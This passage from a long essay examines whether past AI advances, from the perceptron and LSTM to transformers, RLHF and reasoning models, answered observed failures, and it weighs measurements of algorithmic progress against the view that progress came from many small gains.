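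The theory has other weaknesses. AIXI is not computable, so the possible worlds it considers don't include it, and it cannot model itself as part of its environment. The lengths of the programs also depend on the programming language. Genewein and colleagues say this often doesn't matter in the limit, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad enough choice of language can make AIXI assign such a high probability to disaster after any change of behaviour that it never experiments. Unlike Chollet's formula, the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't penalise an agent for knowledge that its designer built in.

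AIXI, the best-developed theory of general intelligence, may even support building on current methods. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, argue in a 2026 report that pretraining can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's way of predicting. A network that predicts text of every kind has to find short descriptions of many different patterns, and in principle larger networks can get closer to AIXI's ideal. The theory would then suggest adding explicit planning. They call these arguments incomplete and say that fundamental shortcomings may still appear.

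One large difference between AIXI and a finished model is that AIXI never stops learning. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the fair comparison is with a network and its training procedure together. By that standard, the bookkeeping model stopped approximating AIXI when its developer stopped training it.

### Theories and repairs

Only AIXI is a developed theory of what general intelligence is, and even it does not give engineers a working design. Chollet offers a definition, but it doesn't require program search, since another method that learned as quickly would also satisfy it. Byrnes predicts that a simple algorithm exists, and discovering it might also produce a theory.

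The other three methods, from LeCun, Sutton and Chollet, are best described as large repairs. Each starts from a failure that anyone can observe and keeps neural networks. LeCun changes what the network predicts, Sutton changes when it learns and from what, and Chollet changes what holds the solution. Each method replaces part of the core, so all three are paradigm shifts by the definition used here, but none requires an explanation of intelligence first.

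These five proposals were not picked at random, and others depart further from today's methods. *Shots on Goal* also lists Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which would replace backpropagation, the procedure nearly all neural networks use to calculate how to adjust their parameters. The forward-forward algorithm has not yet matched backpropagation at large scale.

The failures that LeCun, Sutton and Chollet name are also close to the gaps that Hassabis lists, but he and the critics disagree about whether a large pretrained model will remain at the centre of the system once those gaps are filled. Hassabis would keep one, whereas Sutton would rather start without one. LeCun's position is less settled than his remarks about language models suggest, since Zhang and colleagues list linking H-JEPA's upper levels to language as a future direction, so that people could give it goals in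 words.

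## Whether past inventions in AI were answers to failures

The inventions behind current methods worked, whereas nobody knows yet whether the changes that LeCun, Sutton and Chollet propose will. The inventors usually wrote down what they were trying to fix, so their papers are a good test of two premises of the incremental argument: that people look for new methods when old ones fail, and that they can tell from a failure what to change.

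### Errors that faded away

Before the transformer, most researchers who used neural networks for text or speech used recurrent ones, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. Backpropagation trains such a network by calculating how much each earlier step contributed to a mistake at the end. Sepp Hochreiter showed in his 1991 thesis why this goes wrong with long sequences. Each step back multiplies the error signal by some factor, so over many steps the signal grows out of control if the factor is above one and fades away if it is below one.

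Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, calculated how much the training signal shrinks as it passes back through a network. Each step multiplies the signal by a connection's weight times the slope of the unit's response, and for the usual kind of unit that slope is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps (0.25^10), so the network has almost no way to learn that the start of a sentence affected its end.

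Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's solution, LSTM, adds memory cells to the network. Each cell connects to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and has a response with a slope of 1, so the error signal passes back through it unchanged. This simple version worked badly because the same incoming connection had to let some inputs in and keep others out. They therefore added gates, which learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it. With gates, the network could learn connections across more than 1,000 steps. It was still a recurrent network that learned by small adjustments to its weights.

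This fits both premises well. Hochreiter had found the fault six years earlier and identified the number that had to change. But other researchers working on the same problem tried different repairs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe networks with built-in delays, and a method by Mark Ring that added units when error signals conflicted, which could take 100 extra units to bridge 100 steps. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried several ways of training without the usual error signal, including a form of random search. All of these researchers knew what was wrong, but most chose repairs that nobody uses today.

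### One vector for a whole sentence

By 2014 researchers were translating with a pair of recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the sentence into a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that such systems did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on long ones. It suggested that the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector doesn't have enough room for a long, complicated sentence.

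Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, made the same guess and changed that part. Their encoder keeps a separate vector for each word. Before the decoder writes a word, it scores every source word for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. This method, called attention, was at this point only an addition to a system that kept both of its recurrent networks.

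They tested their diagnosis by training the old and new designs on the same data. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words translated better than a model without it trained on sentences of up to 50. The best version showed no drop in quality on sentences of 50 words or more. So the fixed-length vector did cause the trouble with long sentences. But attention also improved the translation of short sentences, which there was no particular reason to expect from the stated failure. And it did not fix the systems' other big weakness, their small vocabulary.

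### Deeper networks that trained worse

Adding layers had made image recognition networks more accurate, until it began to make them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared networks of 20 and 56 layers and found that the deeper one made more mistakes even on the images it had trained on. This is strange, because a 56-layer network could in principle copy the 20-layer one and use its other 36 layers to pass the result along unchanged. The training procedure was therefore failing to find a solution at least as good as the 20-layer network, even though one had to exist.

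They added shortcuts that carry the input of each small group of layers around it and add it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers compute, and y is what they pass on. If a group of layers should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on new images from 27.94% to 28.54% without shortcuts, but lowered it from 27.88% to 25.03% with them. The shortcuts added no parameters, and He and colleagues changed nothing else in the network or the training procedure.

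"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" offers a fix for very deep plain networks without establishing why they had failed. It argues that fading error signals were an unlikely cause, because checks showed that the signals stayed healthy. It conjectures that these networks learn extremely slowly, and leaves the question for later work. People can therefore find the right part to change without understanding the failure, which supports the incremental view and challenges the view that a theory has to come first.

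### Networks that could only read in order

The transformer came from a different kind of complaint. When *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it, recurrent networks were the best available method for translation, but they were slow to train. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network must compute its summary of the first nine words before its summary of the first ten. A developer with a thousand processors therefore can't divide a long text among them.

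Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and used only attention to relate words to one another, so that a layer can process every word at once. They kept the encoder, the decoder, attention, and the shortcuts that He and colleagues had introduced for images. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so they added a signal to each word to mark its position. Other groups had tried to remove the same bottleneck with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. In those designs, the number of operations needed to link two words grows with the distance between them.

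The repair created a new problem for long texts. For a text of n words and vectors of length d, an attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². The original transformer used vectors of length 512, so attention takes about a tenth as much computation as recurrence on a sentence of 50 words, but about 195 times as much on a text of 100,000 words. Hardly anyone was translating texts that long in one piece in 2017. Now that people want models to read whole books, the amount of computation attention needs is itself a failure, and Mamba is one response to it.

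By the definition used here, the transformer was a paradigm shift because it replaced the core of the architecture, yet nearly every part of it already existed. Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to improve a recurrent network, and three years later the transformer used attention in place of recurrence. Each change addressed a specific problem with the existing method, and together they led to its replacement.

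### Models that ignored instructions

OpenAI's GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often did not do what its users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argued that making a model bigger doesn't in itself fix this. It blamed the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following an instruction helpfully.

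They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trained on these.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second network would rate highly.

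The architecture and pretraining stayed the same. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a lack of size was clearly not GPT-3's problem. The tuned models lost some skill on standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary next-token training into the third stage.

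However, Christiano, one of Ouyang's co-authors, had developed this technique with colleagues in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, not to fix language models. They wanted to teach a robot things like a backflip, for which it is hard to write a scoring rule but easy to say which of two attempts looks better. GPT-3's failure explains why OpenAI used the technique on GPT-3, but not where the technique came from.

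### Reasoning step by step

Language models were also poor at problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that making models larger had not been enough for arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Without changing the model itself, they put eight examples with written-out reasoning before the question, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

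Wei and colleagues then tested whether the method helped simply because a longer answer gives the model more computation. They had the model print a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning steps. That did not help, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer, so the steps themselves seemed to matter. But the method only worked well in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent nonsense. In this case, the repair and scale depended on each other.

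Developers then began to train models to reason in this way. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this type, o1, in 2024 but published little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek fully described its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper objected to the usual practice of training on reasoning written by people, because such examples are expensive and a model that copies them may never find a better way to reason.

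DeepSeek kept its existing pretrained model and used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, plus one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. After the model was trained on scores calculated this way, its accuracy on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

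The reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek's researchers then built a second version, which they first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They also added a reward for staying in one language, even though it slightly lowered performance. They had initially blamed human-style examples and removed them, but found that they needed some.

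### How far to trust a stated motive

These six cases support the first premise somewhat less strongly than they seem to, because researchers write a paper's introduction after they know how the work turned out, and reviewers expect it to open with a problem. The biologist Peter Medawar argued in 1963, for much the same reason, that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to them. Someone who found a useful trick by accident would probably still present it as the solution to a known problem.

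The claim that an invention answered a failure is more convincing when people complained about the failure before anyone had repaired it, or when several groups were working on it at once. LSTM is a clear case. Residual networks and the transformer are also good cases, since He and colleagues cite earlier reports that deeper networks trained worse, and Vaswani and colleagues name three rival attempts to avoid sequential computation. Attention is a weaker case, because the diagnosis and the repair came out in the same month and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio worked on both.

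The second premise has weaker support than the first. In each case the inventors blamed a particular part and changed it, and the change worked. But every successful repair looks like this in hindsight. Researchers who designed rivals to LSTM and the transformer also blamed a particular part, often the same one, and most of their designs did not last. A failure usually gave researchers a good idea of which part to change, but they had to find out by experiment how to change it.

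### Ideas from brains, physics and video games

The oldest ancestor of today's networks doesn't fit the pattern so well. Frank Rosenblatt was a psychologist, and the machine he described in *The Perceptron* (1958) was a theory of how brains store information. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of "association cells", which fire when their total input reaches a threshold and feed a set of responses. Learning changes how much influence each association cell has, until similar pictures tend to produce the same response.

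Rosenblatt (1962) later insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognising patterns. He was responding to a failure in other people's theories, not in an AI program. Earlier models treated the brain as a logical circuit, and he complained that they needed unrealistically precise wiring. Their supporters thought they could refine the models until they were realistic. Rosenblatt answered that "a mere refinement or improvement" could never account for biological intelligence, and that the field needed a new principle. So the perceptron fits the first premise if the failure of a theory counts, but its inventor explicitly rejected the incremental approach.

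Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are another mixed case. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, begin with an old problem in statistics. A model flexible enough to describe real images is usually impossible to calculate with. A program can score how plausible any one image looks, but to turn the scores into probabilities, it must divide each score by the total for all possible images. Even at 10 by 10 pixels in black and white, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible images. The paper lists more than half a dozen earlier methods that had eased the problem without removing it.

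The idea for diffusion models came from statistical physics, where diffusion describes how a drop of ink spreads through water. Researchers gradually add random noise to an image until only noise is left. A network learns to undo each step, and can then start from pure noise and work backwards to a new image. Because each step is small, the calculations are easy. The failure of earlier methods gave researchers a reason to look for something new, but a field that studied only its own failures would probably have missed this idea or found it much later.

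The return of neural networks in 2012 is the hardest case for the first premise. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its basic design was old, as LeCun had trained convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits in 1989. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports some repairs, including units whose response doesn't flatten out for large inputs, which made training faster. But AlexNet also depended on an efficient program for graphics chips and on a very large dataset. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also considers better hardware and large datasets crucial to the success of deep learning.

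Manufacturers had developed graphics chips mainly for video games, not in response to a failure of neural networks. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues did build the ImageNet dataset in response to a failure they saw in the field, which they thought was paying too much attention to algorithms and too little to data. But the dataset addressed that failure without changing the method. Between 1989 and 2012, convolutional networks went from a niche tool to the best method in computer vision, and most of what changed was outside the networks themselves.

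### The perceptron controversy

An inventor can respond to a failure quickly, but a research community has to decide whether the method deserves more work, and it can decide badly. The best-known example followed the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain simple tasks.

The easiest of these to follow is to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights a and b, and fires if their weighted sum is greater than a threshold t. It has to do the following:

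- With both inputs off, it must stay silent, so t is at least 0.
- With only one input on, it must fire, so a and b are each greater than t.
- With both inputs on, it must stay silent, so a + b is at most t.

But if a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is at least 0. The requirements contradict each other, so no choice of weights will work, however long the unit trains.

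The limit disappears if the network has another layer between input and output. One unit can detect "at least one input is on", another can detect "both are on", and a third can fire when the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. Their proofs didn't cover training such networks, but they suspected that extending the approach would be "sterile". Triple Ampersand (2020) says they believed that only their own approach, symbolic AI, could overcome the perceptron's limits.

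The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how people came to understand Minsky and Papert's book. In what he calls the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to give them up. He argues that this interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. Specialists had much more room to disagree about what the proofs meant. He takes the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as further evidence of this, and points out that people then rewrote the official history.

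The repair was fairly modest. Rosenblatt's units either fire or don't, so a tiny change to a weight usually makes no difference to the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. With units that respond smoothly, backpropagation can calculate how every weight in every layer affects the error. Paul Werbos described how to do this in a 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. By then, a limit of one design had counted against a whole family of designs for about 17 years.

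Olazaran makes a good case that the verdict went well beyond what the proofs showed. It is harder to say how much the verdict set back research. The computers of 1970 were far too slow to train a network like AlexNet, and the photographs needed to train it weren't available. With more money, researchers might have found backpropagation ten years earlier and still had little to use it on.

### Expert systems and the wrong kind of patience

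Symbolic AI later had the opposite problem. In the 1970s and 1980s its main commercial product was the expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Some worked very well. In one evaluation, for example, MYCIN recommended antibiotics for blood infections about as well as specialists did. But expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly when a case fell outside their rules. Douglas Lenat's favourite illustration was a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car.

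Lenat blamed the programs' failures on a lack of common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that common sense down. According to Wang's guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the Cyc team expected to need at least a million facts. The project was an incremental repair that kept everything that already worked. Over decades it collected many millions of rules and facts, but it never became the general system that Lenat wanted. Nguyen also names brittleness and an inability to scale as the weaknesses that limited symbolic AI.

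Most researchers gave up on perceptrons, a method that needed one good repair. Lenat spent most of his career trying to repair expert systems, without success. In both cases the researchers had good reasons and a precise description of the failure, but the description didn't show whether the failure was worth repairing. People now disagree about the same question for language models.

Wang describes another response to failure, which is to change the goal. Early AI researchers tried to build thinking machines. When this proved too difficult, the mainstream of the field gradually turned to programs for particular tasks in the 1970s and 1980s. Since failure depends on what people want, for a couple of decades a lack of general intelligence hardly counted as a failure. Those who still wanted general intelligence had to start their own conferences.

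### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the computers and software of the time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly, while graphics chips do it very fast. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

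So when a method fails, the network may be badly designed or the computer may be unsuited to it, and someone who sees only the poor result can't tell which. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as a transformer, but current chips carry out its operations at a tenth of the speed. It will take five times as long to train, and most people will conclude that it is a worse idea. Hooker mentions capsule networks, Hinton's design for recognising objects from different angles, which ran slowly because they needed operations that existing chips and their software handled badly.

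The transformer won this lottery. Vaswani and colleagues complained that recurrent networks can't use many processors at once, but how much that matters depends partly on the chips available. On a computer that was extremely fast at running steps one after another, the failure would have been much smaller, and they might have had no reason to replace recurrence. Chip designers have since worked hard to make transformers run faster, so a rival now has to be good enough to make up for that advantage.

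Tests have a similar effect. Nguyen points out that a benchmark turns performance into a target, so researchers refine the methods that raise the score and drop those that don't. He suggests that AI systems may still be bad at long-term continual learning partly because no good benchmark for it exists. The bookkeeping model's forgetfulness may have lasted so long because nobody measured it. He also cites the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that a small change in the choice of tasks can alter which method ranks first. The first premise therefore needs a qualification, because people mainly respond to the failures they measure.

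### A few companies and one architecture

Whether researchers repair an idea or drop it also depends on who is paying them. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from companies, up from 60% the year before. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In 2020, Joel Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers and found that research had stopped becoming more varied, and that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones.

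In his guide, updated in February 2026, Wang complains that many people now equate AGI with language models and don't know there are alternatives. He has an interest in saying so, because he has spent decades working on one of them, but his list of active AGI projects partly supports him. It includes several designs based on theories of human thought, while ChatGPT is the only entry for language models because Wang considers them so similar.

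Like the established makers of piston engines, a company that has spent billions of dollars on transformers has good reasons to repair them. Its chips suit transformers, and a small improvement pays off immediately across many users. The next inventions are therefore more likely to be modest changes to current methods, partly because of how the industry is organised. A long run of repairs would be weak evidence that repairs are enough for AGI, since companies would keep making them while they were profitable, whether or not they could lead to AGI.

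Concentration may also help new ideas in one respect, since a large company can afford to test an unusual design at a scale that no university could pay for. Google could have kept recurrent networks in 2017 but replaced them, though it did so when its own researchers proposed a design that trained faster on hardware the company already had.

### The inventions that nobody remembers

The cases in this section are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor sample of everything people have tried. Suppose researchers pursue 1,000 ideas. Of these, 900 respond to a known failure, and 1% of them succeed. The other 100 come from curiosity or from another science, and 3% of them succeed. Nine of the twelve successes, or three quarters, will then be answers to failures, even though the other ideas were three times as likely to work.

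The three-quarters figure is the right one for guessing where the next successful invention will come from, because it already reflects how many people are working on each kind of idea. Success rates matter more for deciding what to fund, and calculating them requires a list of failures as well as successes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave such a list of failures for a single problem when they went through their rivals' methods.

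What people remember about the successes is also biased. An invention with a clear problem and a clear solution makes a better story, so teachers repeat it, and people may come to describe an accidental discovery as though it had been made to solve a problem. Olazaran showed that people in the field had rewritten its history at least once. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, which surveys historical writing on machine learning, concludes that historical research could be useful to people in the field but is still far from realising its potential. Until historians have studied the abandoned methods as carefully as the famous ones, nobody can say how often a good idea was abandoned when it needed only one more repair.

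## Whether progress came from many small gains or a few large ones

The history of an invention shows what its inventors wanted to fix, but not how much the invention helped. The transformer may have improved language models more than everything else since 2012 combined, or it may have been one useful change among hundreds. If it accounts for most of the improvement, the largest step so far was a paradigm shift, which would be some evidence against expecting a series of modest repairs to lead to AGI.

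### Holding performance fixed

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much computation methods from different years need to reach it. If a 2020 method needs 9 × 10^20 operations to reach a given prediction error and a 2022 method needs 3 × 10^20, the newer method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 3. Cheaper chips don't affect this number, because it is a ratio of operations.

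Gains from successive changes roughly multiply. Ten changes with a 1.2-fold gain each give a total gain of about 6.2-fold (1.2^10), and so does one change with a 6.2-fold gain. Someone who knows only the total therefore can't tell whether it came from many small gains or one large one.

If researchers know the separate gains, they can use logarithms to divide the credit. Suppose one change gives a fourfold gain and another a twofold gain. Together they give an eightfold gain, or three doublings. The first change supplied two of those doublings, so it gets 67% of the credit.

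### A smooth curve through 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for the years up to 2023. They gathered results for 231 language models on standard samples of text, then took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an "effective" number:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and g is the rate at which methods improve. A later model therefore counts as larger than it is. The amount of data gets the same adjustment, with its own rate. In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months.

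At that rate, the saving from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues advise caution about this figure because their data don't directly show a saving that large. The 95% interval for the halving time also runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over nine years gives savings ranging from 3 million-fold down to 210-fold.

The computation developers used grew even faster, by a factor of about a million. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in prediction to scale and the rest to better algorithms.

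Their formula can't show whether the algorithmic part came in large or small pieces, because it assumes that g never changes. It would fit the same kind of smooth curve to one breakthrough or a thousand small changes. They added a separate term for the transformer and estimated its gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so most of the gain would have come from other changes.

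### Taking the methods apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those other changes by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual parts for other versions, and measured how much computation each variant needed. The parts included the function that sets how strongly a unit responds, the method for marking word order, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

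Most of the changes improved the result by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, and including the earlier switch from LSTM to transformer, the gains should have given a total factor of 21.7, but the actual total was 7.9. Presumably some of the changes partly fix the same problem, so after one is made, the next has less left to fix. Multiplying the gains that separate papers report for separate tricks is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

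Gundlach and colleagues then added other people's estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. This brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

They found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and measured how far each model's error was above the minimum that any model could reach. Each tenfold increase in computation cut this excess error by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for transformers. This difference compounds as computation increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computation that developers used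 in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

By contrast, later refinements to the transformer hardly changed how fast it improved with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of its parts with early versions, the error fell almost as quickly as it had with the newer ones.

They found one other change whose value grows with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make the model larger. With 100 times the computation, this meant using about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that increasing both parameters and data roughly tenfold works better. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models.

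The full reconstruction for 2023 comes to about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) | What developers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% | The core of the architecture |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% | Only the proportions |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% | Individual parts |

The exact figures are uncertain. The computation used in 2023 was tens of thousands of times greater than in the largest of these experiments, and a 25% change in the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far longer finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the one tested. But the first two rows of the table still accounted for most of the total under every variation that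 Gundlach and colleagues tried.

The second row is more surprising because the rebalancing, a very incremental change, produced a larger gain than all the altered parts in the third row. Developers kept the same network and training objective and changed two numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that relies heavily on these experiments, describes the rebalancing as the correction of one mistake.

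### How one invention can look like steady progress

When a change in methods is more valuable at larger scales, its measured gain depends on how much computation is used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods seem to give a gain of about 3.3. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, and the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain would be 2.5. The difference between the two figures arises only because the company used more computation in 2026.

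Over many years this can look like progress when there is none. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who invent nothing and train the same kind of transformer every year with more computation. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when it is measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when it is measured against an ordinary transformer.

So a steady curve is weak evidence that small discoveries arrived steadily. Part of the smooth trend in Ho and colleagues' data could come from a single 2017 invention that became more valuable each year as companies spent more.

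### The claim that small changes stack up

Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, attributing gains in efficiency largely to "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite Ding and colleagues (2023), apparently *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to make language models more efficient that covers data, architectures, training, tuning and use.

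A survey like this is good evidence that researchers have made many changes, but poor evidence about which ones mattered. A list of the transformer and 99 minor tricks has 100 entries whether the transformer supplied 1% of the gain or 90%. For language models up to 2023, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence, and they suggest that progress came from a few large gains.

The claim holds up better for the years after the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or a little under a doubling each year.

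The improvement in data looks like the patient engineering that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025 people were collecting text from the whole web and training a separate program to pick out the pages that improve models.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio of gains from data to gains from recipes would be the same for large models. Small models have little capacity, so bad text hurts them more. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers use more computation, since large training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't. A test on small models mostly doesn't measure that benefit.

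### Reasoning models and the pace since 2024

Prediction error leaves out whatever developers do after pretraining, so researchers have also tried to measure progress from test scores. But models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, therefore puts models and tests on a single scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, combined these scores with estimates of training computation and found that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a sixth each year.

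This total could also have come from either many small gains or a few large ones, but the scores over time give a clue. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on the group's index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The rate changed at roughly the time developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that scores had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without such training.

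The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at the companies separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit the second acceleration to AI agents that help write the code for new models. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from the same new stage of training, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

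Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The two models have almost equal pretraining errors. An incremental change can therefore have a very large effect.

The most recent evidence is a December 2026 article by Anthropic's Kaplan about how to measure what models can do. 机器之心 reports that he thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in their capabilities over the past few years. He says that pretraining error is now a far better guide to a model's ability than the computation used to train it. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

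The two accounts seem to conflict because Ho and colleagues gave most of the credit to computation, but their analysis ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining. Kaplan also still thinks computation may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, making training data and reinforcement learning. Even if algorithms produced the gains, researchers used a great deal of computation to find those algorithms.

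Kaplan's judgement counts against the simplest form of the scaling view, but he credits algorithms as a whole, so it doesn't help to decide between many small changes and a few large ones. The scores of Anthropic's recent models don't help either. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4 on its index, and these nearly equal steps could have come from dozens of small adjustments or from one major new idea per model.

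### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies suddenly leap ahead, as a guide to what might happen with AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 historical trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the new level arrived. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

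Fifteen of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least 100 years. In 12 of the 38 (32%), such a jump was also a clear break from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these breaks. One was the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive. On average, clear breaks of this size supplied 14% of a trend's total progress.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 8%. It judges that 12 of 50 technologies had shown a big discontinuity and supposes that perhaps a third of those would pass the stricter test.

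These base rates are useful for estimating whether AI will suddenly become much more capable, but much less so for estimating whether its methods will change. The turbojet replaced the core of the aircraft engine, but flight speed records did not jump by more than ten years' worth of progress when jets arrived. The only jump that large between 1903 and 1976 came with the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, when jets were already well established. AlexNet didn't produce a ten-year jump in image recognition either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

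A large jump can also come from existing methods. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for tall structures, but its engineers built it from wrought iron, with methods they knew from railway bridges.

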